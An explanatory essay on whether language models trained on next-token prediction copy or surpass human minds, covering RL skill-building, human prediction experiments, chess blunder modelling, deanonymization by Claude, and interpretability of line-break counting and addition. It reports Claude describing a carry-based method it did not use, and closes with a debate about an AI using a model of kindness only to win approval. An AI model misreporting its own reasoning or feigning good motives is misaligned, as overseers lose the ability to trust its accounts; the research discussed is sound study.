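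It is hard to draw a line between sharpening a model's existing abilities and giving it new ones. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It has about a one in a million chance of completing the solution, so even 256 attempts would almost certainly fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the chance becomes 36%. The base model could already do each step, but the complete solution is, for practical purposes, new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues along these lines that reinforcement learning builds new abilities by improving their parts. Training has to work up from shorter problems, though, because a model that started with the 20-step problem would almost never earn a reward.

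Researchers still disagree about whether a model that knows only the separate skills can learn to combine them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that models with the component skills did learn this through reinforcement learning, and that they still outperformed the starting model when both were allowed up to 512 attempts. When earlier training had already covered the combined task, the starting model caught up within 32 attempts. In *Select and Improve* (2026), by contrast, models that knew only the separate skills didn't improve at all, while models that had practiced two-part problems learned to solve problems with three to five parts.

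Original strategies seem even harder to learn. According to *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning improved models on familiar kinds of math problem but left accuracy near zero on most problems that needed a new approach. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports more encouraging results on families of programming problems that the base model couldn't solve even in many attempts. Standard training failed on these, but in some runs the model suddenly succeeded after a long period of exploration.

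A little teaching can also get a model past the point where it receives no rewards. Cai and colleagues found the problems at the limit of each model's ability, gave the model worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then applied reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than the base models' scores, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. Part of that improvement came from the worked solutions, so the result doesn't show what a model could discover alone.

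If reinforcement learning mostly draws out abilities a model already has, as current evidence on standard tests suggests, next-token training gives models far more ability than they normally show. That would only partly support Yudkowsky's case, because the hidden ability might be copied from people. If reinforcement learning can also build new skills one level at a time, models have a way to surpass human performance that doesn't depend on what next-token training achieved.

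High test scores may overstate what models can do. When Patel interviewed him again in 2025, Sutskever said that developers take inspiration from the public tests when they design reinforcement learning. He thought this, combined with models' poor generalization, could explain why models do better on tests than in real work.

### The mathematical results of 2026

New mathematics is a better test than a benchmark because nobody had written the answer down. On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with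 several proof checkers. A month earlier, *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) covered another AI proof in the same area, which human experts had already worked through.

These results rule out a human ceiling for AI systems that began as text predictors. They are much weaker evidence about text prediction alone, because assistants like Claude are also trained with reinforcement learning and because Alpöge did some of the work. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he had Claude begin in a simpler mathematical setting, then moved the search to another where he thought two ideas could be combined. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end.

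The proof checker also makes rare successes usable. A model that finds a correct proof once in 10,000 attempts is useless to someone who has to read them all. But about 46,000 attempts give a 99% chance of at least one correct proof, and the checker can find it by rejecting the failures. People can therefore benefit from a mathematical ability that a base model shows only rarely, even if reinforcement learning never makes it reliable.

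To find out what next-token training contributes, researchers could ask a base model and its reinforcement-trained version to prove theorems that nobody had proved by the training text's cutoff date. Both models would get the same proof checker and the same number of attempts, with no human guidance. If the base model proved some of the theorems, next-token training alone would have enabled it to do what none of the writers it learned from had done.

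## How well models predict people

The most direct way to compare how well people and language models predict text is to have both guess what comes next in the same passage. Shlegeris and colleagues did this in 2022, when GPT-3 was still one of the strongest models.

### People at the next-token task

In one study, a website showed players a passage of web text one token at a time. The player guessed the next token, saw the right answer, and moved on to the following token. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average, compared with 56% for GPT-3. Even a model with 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

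Part of the gap may come from how text is split into tokens. A model has learned these splits, while a player has to guess whether an unusual word will be split into two tokens or three. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether it shrank because word fragments had confused people or because leaving out fragments also left out rare names, which models predict better than people do.

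Top guesses don't measure perplexity, and nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens. For a second experiment, Shlegeris and colleagues therefore showed 54 people a passage with two candidates for the next token, one real and one generated by GPT-2 small, and had them judge how likely each was to be the real one. These judgments give ratios between probabilities, which are enough to recover the probabilities themselves. If y is the token that actually came next and h(x) is the probability a person gives to token x, then

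$$h(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_x h(x)/h(y)}$$

because all the probabilities add up to 1. In the earlier example, "all" follows "So long and thanks for". Someone who thinks "the" is 0.75 times as likely as "all", "your" 0.34 times and "that" 0.18 times must be giving "all" a probability of 1/(1 + 0.75 + 0.34 + 0.18), or 44%. The researchers could ask about only a few tokens per passage. They drew these from GPT-2's predictions and gave more weight to the ones GPT-2 was unlikely to pick, so that the sample could stand in for the full vocabulary.

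By this estimate, people had a higher perplexity than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. Counting only whole words didn't change that. The estimate is rough. With so few ratios per passage, it tends to come out too low, by up to half a bit in tests on models with known loss. On the other hand, players had to choose among 11 fixed probabilities, and some found the scoring confusing, so the results partly reflect how badly people state probabilities, not just how badly they predict.

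Some earlier writers believed that people predicted text much better than models, with a perplexity of about 12 against 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the 12 to a study in which people rated how human various sentences looked. The study got this figure by fitting a curve to the ratings of sentences from weak models and extending it a long way to reach human writing.

The people who lost to GPT-2 at predicting text could all write more coherently than it could, which is good evidence for Yudkowsky's distinction between predicting and writing. Their losses aren't much evidence about intelligence, because the models had trained on billions of tokens and the players had practiced for a few hours at most.

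### Where readers slow down

People also predict words when nobody asks them to. Readers spend longer on words they don't expect, so researchers can also use reading times to compare people with models. They compute a model's surprisal for each word, which is its loss on that word, and check whether people slow down where the surprisal is high.

For years, models that predicted text better also fitted reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit...*, found the opposite among newer models. They tested 17 models from three families on data from 181 people reading stories and ten people reading newspaper editorials. In each family, the fit got worse with every increase in size. Larger models assigned higher probabilities to nouns, adjectives and names than people's reading times suggested.

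Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, found that larger models fit human reading times worse, especially on the rarest fifth of words. Early in training, learning to predict rare words improved the models' fit. After about two billion tokens, the models became too good at predicting rare words, and the fit declined. The larger models also made more use of text from much earlier in the passage.

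In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, Michaelov and Levy (2026) propose that eye movements depend mostly on much cruder predictions. A reader's eyes usually leave a word within a quarter of a second, probably before the brain has fully combined the previous word with the rest of the sentence. Michaelov and Levy found that reading times were most closely related to how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. Statistics on sequences of three or more words were progressively worse predictors. The language models they tested fit reading times best at roughly the stage of training when their predictions most resembled the simpler statistics.

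If that is right, readers may have richer expectations that their eye movements don't show. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, looked for a match inside the networks by computing what each layer would predict if all the later layers were skipped. With the best inner layer, large models fitted human data at least as well as small ones. Early layers tended to match quick eye movements, and later layers slower responses, such as a brain signal that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears. However, *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) points out that the researchers picked the best layer for each dataset and measured its fit on the same data. This favors models with more layers to choose from.

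The models in these studies were predicting the author's next word, and the researchers compared how improbable the models rated each word with how much it surprised readers. None of the studies tested whether a model can predict a reader. A model that expects a rare surname is better than the reader at guessing what the author wrote, so it isn't surprising that the models' ratings match readers' surprise less closely as models improve.

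### Answers in psychology experiments

Researchers can test how well models predict people's behavior by writing that behavior down as text. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) does this with Psych-201, a dataset of transcripts from hundreds of experiments, with 208,021 participants and about 26 million responses. The experiments range from gambling and memory tests to moral dilemmas and free word association.

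In one transcript, the participant sees a series of letter strings and presses E for a real English word or R for anything else. The participant correctly rejects "bunkpunk" but also rejects "seaplane". A model reads the instructions and everything before the response to "seaplane", and its score depends on the probability it gave to R, the participant's wrong answer. The score is the usual next-token loss, counted only on the human responses.

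The best model, the 72-billion-parameter base model Qwen2.5-72B, had an average loss of 1.557. If the researchers used natural logarithms, as is usual, that is equivalent to giving each response a probability of about 21%. Nobody knows how much better a perfect predictor would do. In the Qwen family, newer generations of base models predicted people better than older ones, and there is no sign yet of the decline that researchers found with reading times. In this task the model predicts the response itself, so learning more about people lowers its loss.

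Post-training made models worse at predicting people in almost every direct comparison. Binz and colleagues measured the harm as an effect size, which divides the change in loss by how much the loss normally varies. The average effect was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for reasoning models and 0.07 for models extended to handle images. These effects are very consistent but small, since by a common convention even 0.2 is a small effect. They are also growing. For Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the effect rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5.

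Post-trained models tend to concentrate their probability on fewer answers, which would raise their loss on anything as variable as human behavior. This can't be the entire explanation, because their top guesses were also less accurate than the base models'. Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites what the base model had learned about human mistakes. The effect was largest in experiments on reasoning and language.

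Other kinds of further training can improve a model's predictions of people. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on an earlier and smaller collection of the same kind of transcripts, predicted people better than it had before fine-tuning, even on new tasks, with an average effect of 0.28. The problem is therefore what developers currently reward, and they could in principle train an assistant that keeps more of the base model's skill at predicting people.

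### Predicting one person

Binz and colleagues also tested whether knowing who the participant is improves predictions. Before each transcript, they put a short interview giving the person's age, gender, nationality, education, diagnoses and questionnaire results, where available. The benefit was close to zero, ranging from −0.02 to 0.02. It was no larger in studies of child development, where age affects behavior.

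This result doesn't show that individuals are unpredictable. By the fiftieth response in a session, the model already has the first 49 as input, so knowing the participant's age may add little. The result is also consistent with GPT-4's success at forecasting survey experiments by answering in the role of many different Americans, because those forecasts only had to get averages right, and a model can do that without accurately predicting any one person's answers.

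Chess provides a comparison in which the extra information is the player's own past games. Maia is a set of networks built to predict human moves. According to *Matilda* (2026), fine-tuning Maia on one player's games improved its predictions of that player's moves by four to five percentage points, but this required at least 5,000 games, and about 1,000 didn't help. A later method needs only about 20 games because it starts from similar players whose style it has already learned.

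Yudkowsky's imagined mind, which gives "mongo" a 20% probability after hearing three made-up words, is far beyond these results. Knowing how invented words usually sound would help, but it would also have to know you. Psych-201 suggests that a list of facts about you would add almost nothing. Everything you ever posted online would be more useful, just as a chess player's old games help predict their moves, though the gains in chess are a few percentage points. Nothing measured so far suggests that a person's posts contain enough information for such a guess.

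### Recognizing an author

Models seem surprisingly good at the reverse task of inferring the person from the text. In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Claude Opus 4.7 passages from her unpublished drafts and asked who had written them. It named her, as she describes in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*. SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026) reports that a friend got the same answer on another computer, so Claude probably wasn't using information from her account. Claude also recognized her from fiction, a movie review, a student progress report and a college application essay.

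Another columnist, Megan McArdle, gave the model shorter and shorter extracts of her writing to see how little it needed to identify her. Her results, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026), ranged from 1,441 words for an old piece to 124 for a eulogy. Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, reports that Claude could also identify him, although he calls himself one of the most minor people to have written anything on the internet. When he asked Claude directly for information about himself, it gave none. Yet it could identify him even from his private instructions to it, after he had removed his location and his most distinctive preferences.

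Picking one writer from a million equally likely candidates requires log₂ 1,000,000, or about 20 bits, nearly as many as the imagined mind needs to guess "mongo". But those bits can come from the entire passage, which for 125 words means an average of 0.16 bits per word. The model also only has to determine which author makes the text *more* likely. If you are twice as likely as other people to write "salutary", each use of the word adds one bit of evidence that you are the author, even if you use it once a year and nobody could predict when.

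Training rewards a base model for recognizing who wrote the first page of a document, because that helps it predict the second. The gain on each word may be small, but it applies to nearly every document. Yudkowsky's claim that predictors have to infer who is writing seems much more realistic here than in the example with nonsense words.

The evidence is still mostly anecdotal, as Techdirt's *The Risks Of Anonymity In The Age Of Generative AI* cautions. People who write about their success may be unusual, and all of these writers had published work online for a model to learn from. Replies to *Claude doesn't know who you are*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describe inconsistent results, and one user found a later model worse than Opus 4.7. Another reader suggested giving a base model a blog post followed by "Posted by" and comparing its answer with the finished assistant's. That would help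 show how much of the skill comes from next-token training.

More systematic work supports the same conclusion. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) reports high accuracy at identifying who wrote news articles in large datasets. The system gives a language model statistics about writing style as well as the text, so this accuracy isn't due to the model alone.

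### Predicting mistakes

Chess is a good place to study human error because a strong program can measure how bad each move is. In *Maia-2*, Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) trained a network on 169 million online games to predict a person's move from the position and both players' ratings. It correctly predicted the person's move 53% of the time on average. Stockfish, a strong chess program, matched people's moves only about 40% of the time. No predictor could reach 100%, since the same player doesn't always make the same move in the same position.

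Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) raised the record to 57.1% with Maia-3 in *Chessformer*, though on a different set of games. On that set, Maia-2 scored 52.0% and GPT-3.5 scored 53.7%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-3.5 was given the earlier moves in each game and Maia-2 wasn't. Still, a general language model predicted chess players' moves about as well as a network designed only for that task.

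Bad chess moves are harder to predict than good ones because, as Tang and colleagues explain, players are trying to find good moves, while mistakes are more random. But some of the error is systematic, in Kulveit's terms. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that the original Maia predicted blunders better than Leela, a strong chess engine, and Maia-2 improved on the original most clearly for bad moves.

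When a network predicts a blunder, it may have failed to identify the better move, or it may have identified that move and predicted that this player wouldn't find it. Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which in *Playing Dumb*. They collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2, with the same parameters, predicts a blunder when set to a low rating and the best move when set to a high one. They trained linear probes to detect 172 features of the board, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were about 96% accurate, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating setting.

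This alone doesn't show that Maia-2 encodes more chess knowledge than the player it is predicting has, because beginners may also recognize a threat without finding the right response. In a more informative experiment, the researchers retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's activations into a move, to pick the best move instead of the human one. On positions left out of the training, this raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4% to 82.8%. The share still reached 80.0% when they retrained the layer using only activations from the highest rating setting.

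So when the network predicted the blunder, it already had most of what it needed to find the better move. That is a little like Yudkowsky's actress, who makes her character's mistakes while knowing better. But Jiao and colleagues trained a separate final layer for each feature, and at most ratings these layers did worse than the original on positions involving other features, so they didn't uncover a single strong player inside the network. They also used positions where Maia-2 was known to find the best move at a higher setting.

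Other results suggest that the network does reproduce some of a weak player's limitations. Tang and colleagues found that Maia-2's representation of who is winning becomes more accurate as the rating setting rises, unlike its representation of simple facts about the board. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that Maia-3 relies on deeper layers at higher ratings, and compares this to how stronger human players plan further ahead.

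Kulveit's point about cognitive economy explains how both can be true. A network that predicts players of every strength has to recognize threats in order to predict the strong ones. The most efficient way to predict the weak ones is then to do most of the same computation but rely on it less.

Language models' mistakes can be hard to interpret. In a familiar puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. If a base model gives "10 cents" a high probability after "A student answered", it may be predicting students accurately. If it does the same in the answer key of a good textbook, it has made the mistake itself. This would be an imitative error, which a model makes because people often make it in the training text.

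Binz and colleagues cite evidence that early language models showed human-like biases in reasoning, and that these tended to disappear in later models with more post-training. The biases could have been good predictions of people or imitative errors, and we can't tell which from the answers alone. Jiao and colleagues mention studies suggesting the opposite failure, that a language model playing a novice may still reason like an expert. They leave open whether language models handle skill as Maia-2 does. Repeating their Maia-2 experiment on a language model would be difficult, because a model asked to answer like a beginner may not answer like any real beginner.

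## Is a trained predictor a copy of a human mind?

When the chess network Maia-2 predicted a weak player's blunder, its activations already contained most of what it needed to find the better move. Yudkowsky expects that language models in general can likewise produce what a person would write without thinking as that person does. The opposite view is that a network trained on enough human text becomes something like a copy of the people who wrote it.

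"Copy" can mean several things. A network might write the same text as a person, use the same concepts, reach answers by the same steps, or want the same things. Training directly optimizes the network to match human text, so the disagreement is about whether its concepts, steps and motives also match.

### From a different task to a different mind

Suppose Yudkowsky's actress plays a man who believes that people first landed on the moon in 1972. She knows it was 1969, remembers what her character believes, and says "1972". The man would simply say what he thought was true. Yudkowsky thinks a good predictor relates to writers as the actress relates to her character. Its training task differs from the task that shaped human minds, so he would be surprised if both tasks had produced the same way of thinking.

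A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* objected that the post's argument is about the training task, while its title and last line make a claim about what the trained networks are. The reviewer considered the claim about the networks still open to debate.

Even a simple task with only one right answer can be done in more than one way. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, describes small networks that learned to add as on a clock, where 10 plus 8 makes 6. A slight difference in architecture was enough to change the method they learned. One kind of network places the numbers around a circle and adds by turning through angles, as you would count forward on a clock face. The other kind uses the midpoint between the two numbers. The midpoints of 2 and 4, of 1 and 5, and of 8 and 10 all lie on the line from 3 to 9, so that line identifies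 pairs that add up to 6.

The dialogue also has an opposite example, in which the structure of English mattered more than the details of the program. The programs word2vec and FastText turn words into lists of numbers. Their lists look completely different because the programs use different code and learned from different text. But if you describe each word by how similar it is to a fixed set of other words, the results from the two programs look almost the same.

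So a difference in task is only weak evidence of a difference in thinking. As Kulveit argued, a system's data, architecture and limits also matter, and they could push it toward either human-like or inhuman methods; only experiments can show which. A person learns from sight, touch and conversation, can hold only a few things in mind, and can spend an hour on a hard sentence. GPT-4 learned from far more text than anyone could read and can compare thousands of tokens at once, but it has only one forward pass for each prediction. It also needed more examples than a person does to learn a pattern.

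### Simulators and characters

Yudkowsky's post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* ends by saying that GPTs are neither imitators nor simulators. The term "simulator" comes from a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, who applies it to any model trained to predict its data, because repeatedly sampling from such a model plays out what its learned probabilities imply. A base model can continue a dialogue between Darth Vader and a nurse without being either character. A common comparison likens the network to the laws of physics and the characters to the objects governed by them.

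The actress and simulator views both separate the network from its characters. The actress view gives the network its own beliefs and plans, whereas the simulator view compares it to the laws of physics, which have none. The simulator view also leaves more room for human-like thinking. If the most efficient way to predict an economist is to run something like the economist's reasoning, that reasoning takes place inside the network while the economist is the character.

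Scott Alexander's argument in Astral Codex Ten applies to all these labels. He describes a series of levels, each of which shaped the one below. Evolution gave people brains that learn, and AI companies gave networks a training procedure. Brains learn largely by predicting the next sensation, and networks by predicting the next token. This learning produces a model of the world, and the machinery that runs the model is the level below it. Alexander suggests, as a deliberate oversimplification, that a child learns addition partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but a child doing sums isn't trying to predict a teacher. By the same reasoning, calling a network a "predictor" describes how it was trained and explains little about how it works.

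Alexander's argument is a good answer to people who say that a language model can't really be reasoning because it only predicts tokens. It also weakens Yudkowsky's inference, since it implies that the two training tasks are alike in kind and differ mainly in their data. But it relies on the theory that prediction is a main organizing principle of the brain, which is influential but unproven. Alexander also expects brains and networks to end up with somewhat different algorithms, and he thinks some of the differences could be important, but his argument doesn't show how large they are.

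### How Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts a line break

The most detailed look at such an algorithm comes from predicting line breaks, a task that people hardly notice. Many old emails, court rulings and computer programs have lines of limited width. When the next word won't fit, the text moves to a new line, and a good predictor has to expect the break. A person can see the edge of the page, but a language model receives only a list of tokens, with no indication of how many characters each one contains.

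In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, does this. In their main example, lines are limited to 50 characters, and the last line is "element with atomic number 13, also called". That line has 42 characters, which leaves eight. The next word should be "aluminum", which takes nine with the space before it, so the right prediction is a line break. If the atomic number had been 50, the next word would have been "tin", which fits.

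The network first estimates how many characters the line contains. Each layer has several attention heads, which collect different information from earlier tokens. Five heads in the first layer do most of the initial counting. Roughly, a head multiplies the number of tokens since the last line break by four, the average length of a token, then adjusts for longer or shorter tokens. Nine tokens would give a first estimate of 36 characters. Different heads specialize in different parts of the line, and heads in the second layer refine the total. The result is still approximate, and probes that read the count from the activations at that stage were typically off by about five characters.

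The network stores the count as a position along a curve that winds through six dimensions. A simpler straight line would work badly for two reasons. It would have to be very long to keep every pair of neighboring counts, such as 42 and 43, distinguishable. Attention heads also compare quantities by multiplying them, and the product of two plain numbers doesn't determine how many characters are left. A count of 42 and a width of 50 give 2,100 with eight characters left, while a count of 30 and a width of 70 give the same product with 40 left.

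A curve solves this problem, as a flat circle is enough to show. Suppose 150 characters make one full turn, and write a for the angle that represents the count and b for the angle that represents the width. Multiplying the coordinates of the two points and adding the results gives

$$\cos a \cos b + \sin a \sin b = \cos(b - a)$$

This depends only on the number of characters left, which is the width minus the count. If an attention head first rotates the count forward by the angle that corresponds to eight characters, the result is highest when exactly eight characters are left.

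Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the real, more complicated curves. Each of these "boundary heads" rotates the curve for the current count until it almost lines up with the curve for the width, which the network stored at the previous line break. A single head isn't enough, because one of them gives similar output whether five or 17 characters are left. So the network uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes all the distances that matter.

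Finally, the network compares the space left with the length of the word it predicts. It represents these two quantities in almost perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't. In the aluminum example, this comparison makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely.

The researchers tested this account by changing the activations. Removing the six dimensions that hold the count greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Replacing the stored count with the average for another count changed whether the network broke the line. They also created a kind of optical illusion by inserting "@@" into the aluminum text. In records of changes to computer code, these symbols can mark a new place to start counting, and some of the counting heads attend to them. The insertion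 diverted those heads' attention and disrupted the prediction. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had only a moderate effect, and most of those with a large effect also come from code.

A person who typed those lines either saw the margin or let software handle it. The text contains no reasoning about character counts for the network to copy, so training had to produce a method from the positions of the line breaks alone. This is a small example of what Yudkowsky's inference would lead us to expect, because the network lacked information that the writer had and makes up for this with a calculation the writer never did.

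The method may still resemble what brains do. Mammals have place cells, which fire when an animal is at a particular location, and boundary cells, which fire at a particular distance from a wall. In Claude, ten components each respond to a particular range of counts, and others respond to particular distances from the end of the line. The ranges widen as the counts grow, much as people's sense of number gets coarser for larger quantities. Alexander mentions cells that help animals track their location through patterns of activity shaped like a torus, the surface of a doughnut, though nobody is aware of a torus in their head. Claude's curves seem less alien when compared with neurons than with the experience of running out of space on a birthday card.

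### The same count in open models

Claude's parameters aren't public, so other researchers looked for the same mechanism in models anyone can download. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) wrapped a thousand web documents into lines of at most 150 characters and checked how often each model predicted the line breaks. It also measured how well a linear probe could read the character count from the best layer.

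| Model | Line breaks predicted | R² of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12–20%, depending on size | 0.36 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 0.87 |

The largest GPT-2 did far worse than Pythia-410m, although it has more than three times as many parameters. T-Tech suggests that the models' training data contained different amounts of text with fixed line widths. The models that did well also showed a smooth, spiral-like curve when T-Tech plotted their average activations. The shape alone is weak evidence, because the spiral made about one turn over the 150 characters tested, and the plotting method, principal component analysis, tends to turn any smoothly changing quantity into waves of about that length.

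*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports the missing test of cause and effect in one of these models, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Removing the three dimensions that contain most of the spiral made the model's line breaks much less accurate at every width tested, while removing three random dimensions made almost no difference. Llama uses the count less skillfully than Claude does, and its line breaks missed the right place by 13.5 characters on average.

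They then trained Llama to make its spiral more regular, without ever rewarding it for correct line breaks. The average error fell to 7.3 characters, compared with 4.6 after ordinary training on the task. But copying just the improved spiral into the original network reduced the error only to 12.9, so the spiral is only part of the mechanism, and the training must have changed other things that also reduce the error.

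*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) examines how a larger Llama model writes a sentence of exactly twelve words. A mechanism in the model compares the current position with the target length, using the same geometric pattern that Claude uses for line breaks. The mechanism is also active when the model formats tables or ends a DNA sequence at the right point. Different companies trained Llama and Claude, so transformers probably tend to find this method when they have to keep track of length.

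### Adding one way and explaining another

Unlike line breaks, addition has a human method that a network could copy. School textbooks explain how to add the ones, carry if necessary, and then add the tens. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 when it has to answer immediately.

The network adds the two numbers along two paths at the same time. One path estimates the sum at roughly 92. The other works out only the last digit, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The network never carries a 1 from one column to the next, because the estimate already accounts for the tens.

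When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. According to Anthropic, Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do mental arithmetic without such guidance. Two parallel paths also fit into a forward pass more easily than a column-by-column method.

This is the clearest single case of a model imitating a human explanation while predicting the answer by a different method. It also complicates Kulveit's point about the schoolchild who forgets to carry, because a network that adds as Claude does has no carry to leave out. To predict the child's answer, it would have to combine the last digit with a separate sum of the tens, so it might need a different method from the human's even to reproduce a predictable mistake.

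Claude and people differ less here than they first appear to, though. Many people also estimate when they add in their heads, and like Claude, they have memorized the sums of single digits. People can't observe most of their own mental processes either, so Claude's false account of its method doesn't make it unlike us. Someone who knows instantly that 6 plus 9 is 15, for example, can't say how the answer came to mind.

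Not all models necessarily add this way. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a spiral and proposed that they add by rotating it, like the hands of a clock. Todd and colleagues describe a related method for questions such as "What month is four months after June?" Llama treats June as 6 and adds 4, using ordinary base-10 arithmetic rather than a cycle of twelve. It was always right when the total was 12 or less, but got only 36% right on a test with totals up to 96. Turning months into numbers is a fairly human approach, though people aren't taught to do the addition with spirals.

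### Where models and people agree

Other parts of Anthropic's study found steps that a person would recognize. When asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Claude activates its representation of Texas, then uses it to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced Texas with California inside the network, the answer changed to Sacramento. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French or Chinese, Claude represents smallness and oppositeness with many of the same internal components in each language, and translates the result into the right language near the end. The proportion of components shared between languages was more than twice that of a smaller model. This is much easier to explain if the network has learned the concepts that phrases express than if it only stores the phrases.

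Claude also plans its rhymes. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it activated the word "rabbit" before starting the next line, then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the new line ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it ended in "green". The researchers had expected to find no planning. Human poets often choose a rhyme first and write toward it, although published poems rarely mention this. Claude's method resembles theirs, perhaps because choosing the rhyme first is a good way to produce a line that both rhymes and makes sense.

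These findings probably overstate the similarity somewhat. Researchers identify a component by looking at the texts that activate it, so components that match a human concept are the easiest to label. Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Claude 3.5 Haiku has also had post-training, so we can't be sure every mechanism came from next-token prediction.

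Brain recordings provide a comparison that doesn't depend on such labels. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, used recordings of three people who each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. They gave the same text to language models and measured how well brain activity at each moment matched the activations in each layer. Deeper layers best matched later parts of the brain's response to a word. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.99. Untrained networks didn't show this pattern. In a family of models that differ only in size, the correlation rose from 0.44 for the smallest to 0.96 for the largest.

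The 0.99 shows only that nine layers match the brain in nearly the right order, not that the models reproduce 99% of what the brain does. Any system that starts with the form of a word and then works out its meaning in context might show much the same order. Raugel and colleagues describe the convergence as partial and compare it to the wings that bats and birds evolved separately. A more skeptical paper, cited in *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models* (2026), attributes apparent matches between models and brains to fragile methods and overlooked confounds.

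*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) reports that specializing a model in one area of thinking makes its activations align more closely with the brain system associated with that area. These brain systems deal mostly with things other than language. Control changes without such content had no similar effect. A prompt worked about as well as further training, which suggests that the relevant structure was already in the model. However, the overall match with the brain didn't improve.

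Models seem to share some human habits of reasoning too. People are more likely to accept a bad argument if they believe its conclusion, which is an example of what psychologists call a content effect. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) cites a 2024 paper that found content effects in language models on reasoning tasks. As with the bat-and-ball puzzle, though, the answers alone don't show whether the model shares the habit or is predicting people who have it.

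### What unlike machinery can show

The line-break and addition studies are enough to reject the strongest version of the copy view, that a network is a copy of the people who wrote its training text. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers immediately, it doesn't add the way people do or the way they say they do, and it keeps to line widths by calculations that no writer performs. Yudkowsky was therefore right that predicting human text needn't reproduce the processes that created it. He also suggested that GPTs don't think as humans do, but two small tasks can't establish that for everything else a model does.

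A network can also share many concepts and habits with people even though its mechanisms differ from theirs. A calculator and an abacus represent the same numbers, and Claude's unfamiliar way of adding gives the same sums as ours. In the Dallas example, the network goes from a city to its state to the state's capital, as a person with a map would. A network can learn human concepts because they are useful for predicting what people write, and human habits because people's writing is full of them.

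How human a model's thinking is may also depend on whether we look at its written reasoning or at the computation within a single forward pass. In one forward pass, the network can only use methods that fit into its layers. When a model writes out its working, it can carry the 1 on the page as a student would, and later tokens can build on that step. Christiano's view that models do much of their useful thinking by following human steps could therefore be right about the written reasoning but wrong about the computation that produces each word.

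Motives are harder to judge than concepts or methods. In *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, one character says that predicting a conversation in a bar doesn't make you drunk, and predicting the words of kind people doesn't make a system kind. The other replies that a network which predicts the answers to clock arithmetic really does the arithmetic, so a network that reliably computes kind behavior might be all we need. The first answers that an AI could use its model of a kind person only to work out which outputs people will approve of. The second doubts that today's language models contain a separate agent that could do this. Finding spirals and parallel paths in a network doesn't settle the disagreement, because a network with unfamiliar machinery could have human motives, different ones or none. Researchers would have to study what a model does when its apparent motives conflict,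 and which parts of the network determine its choice.
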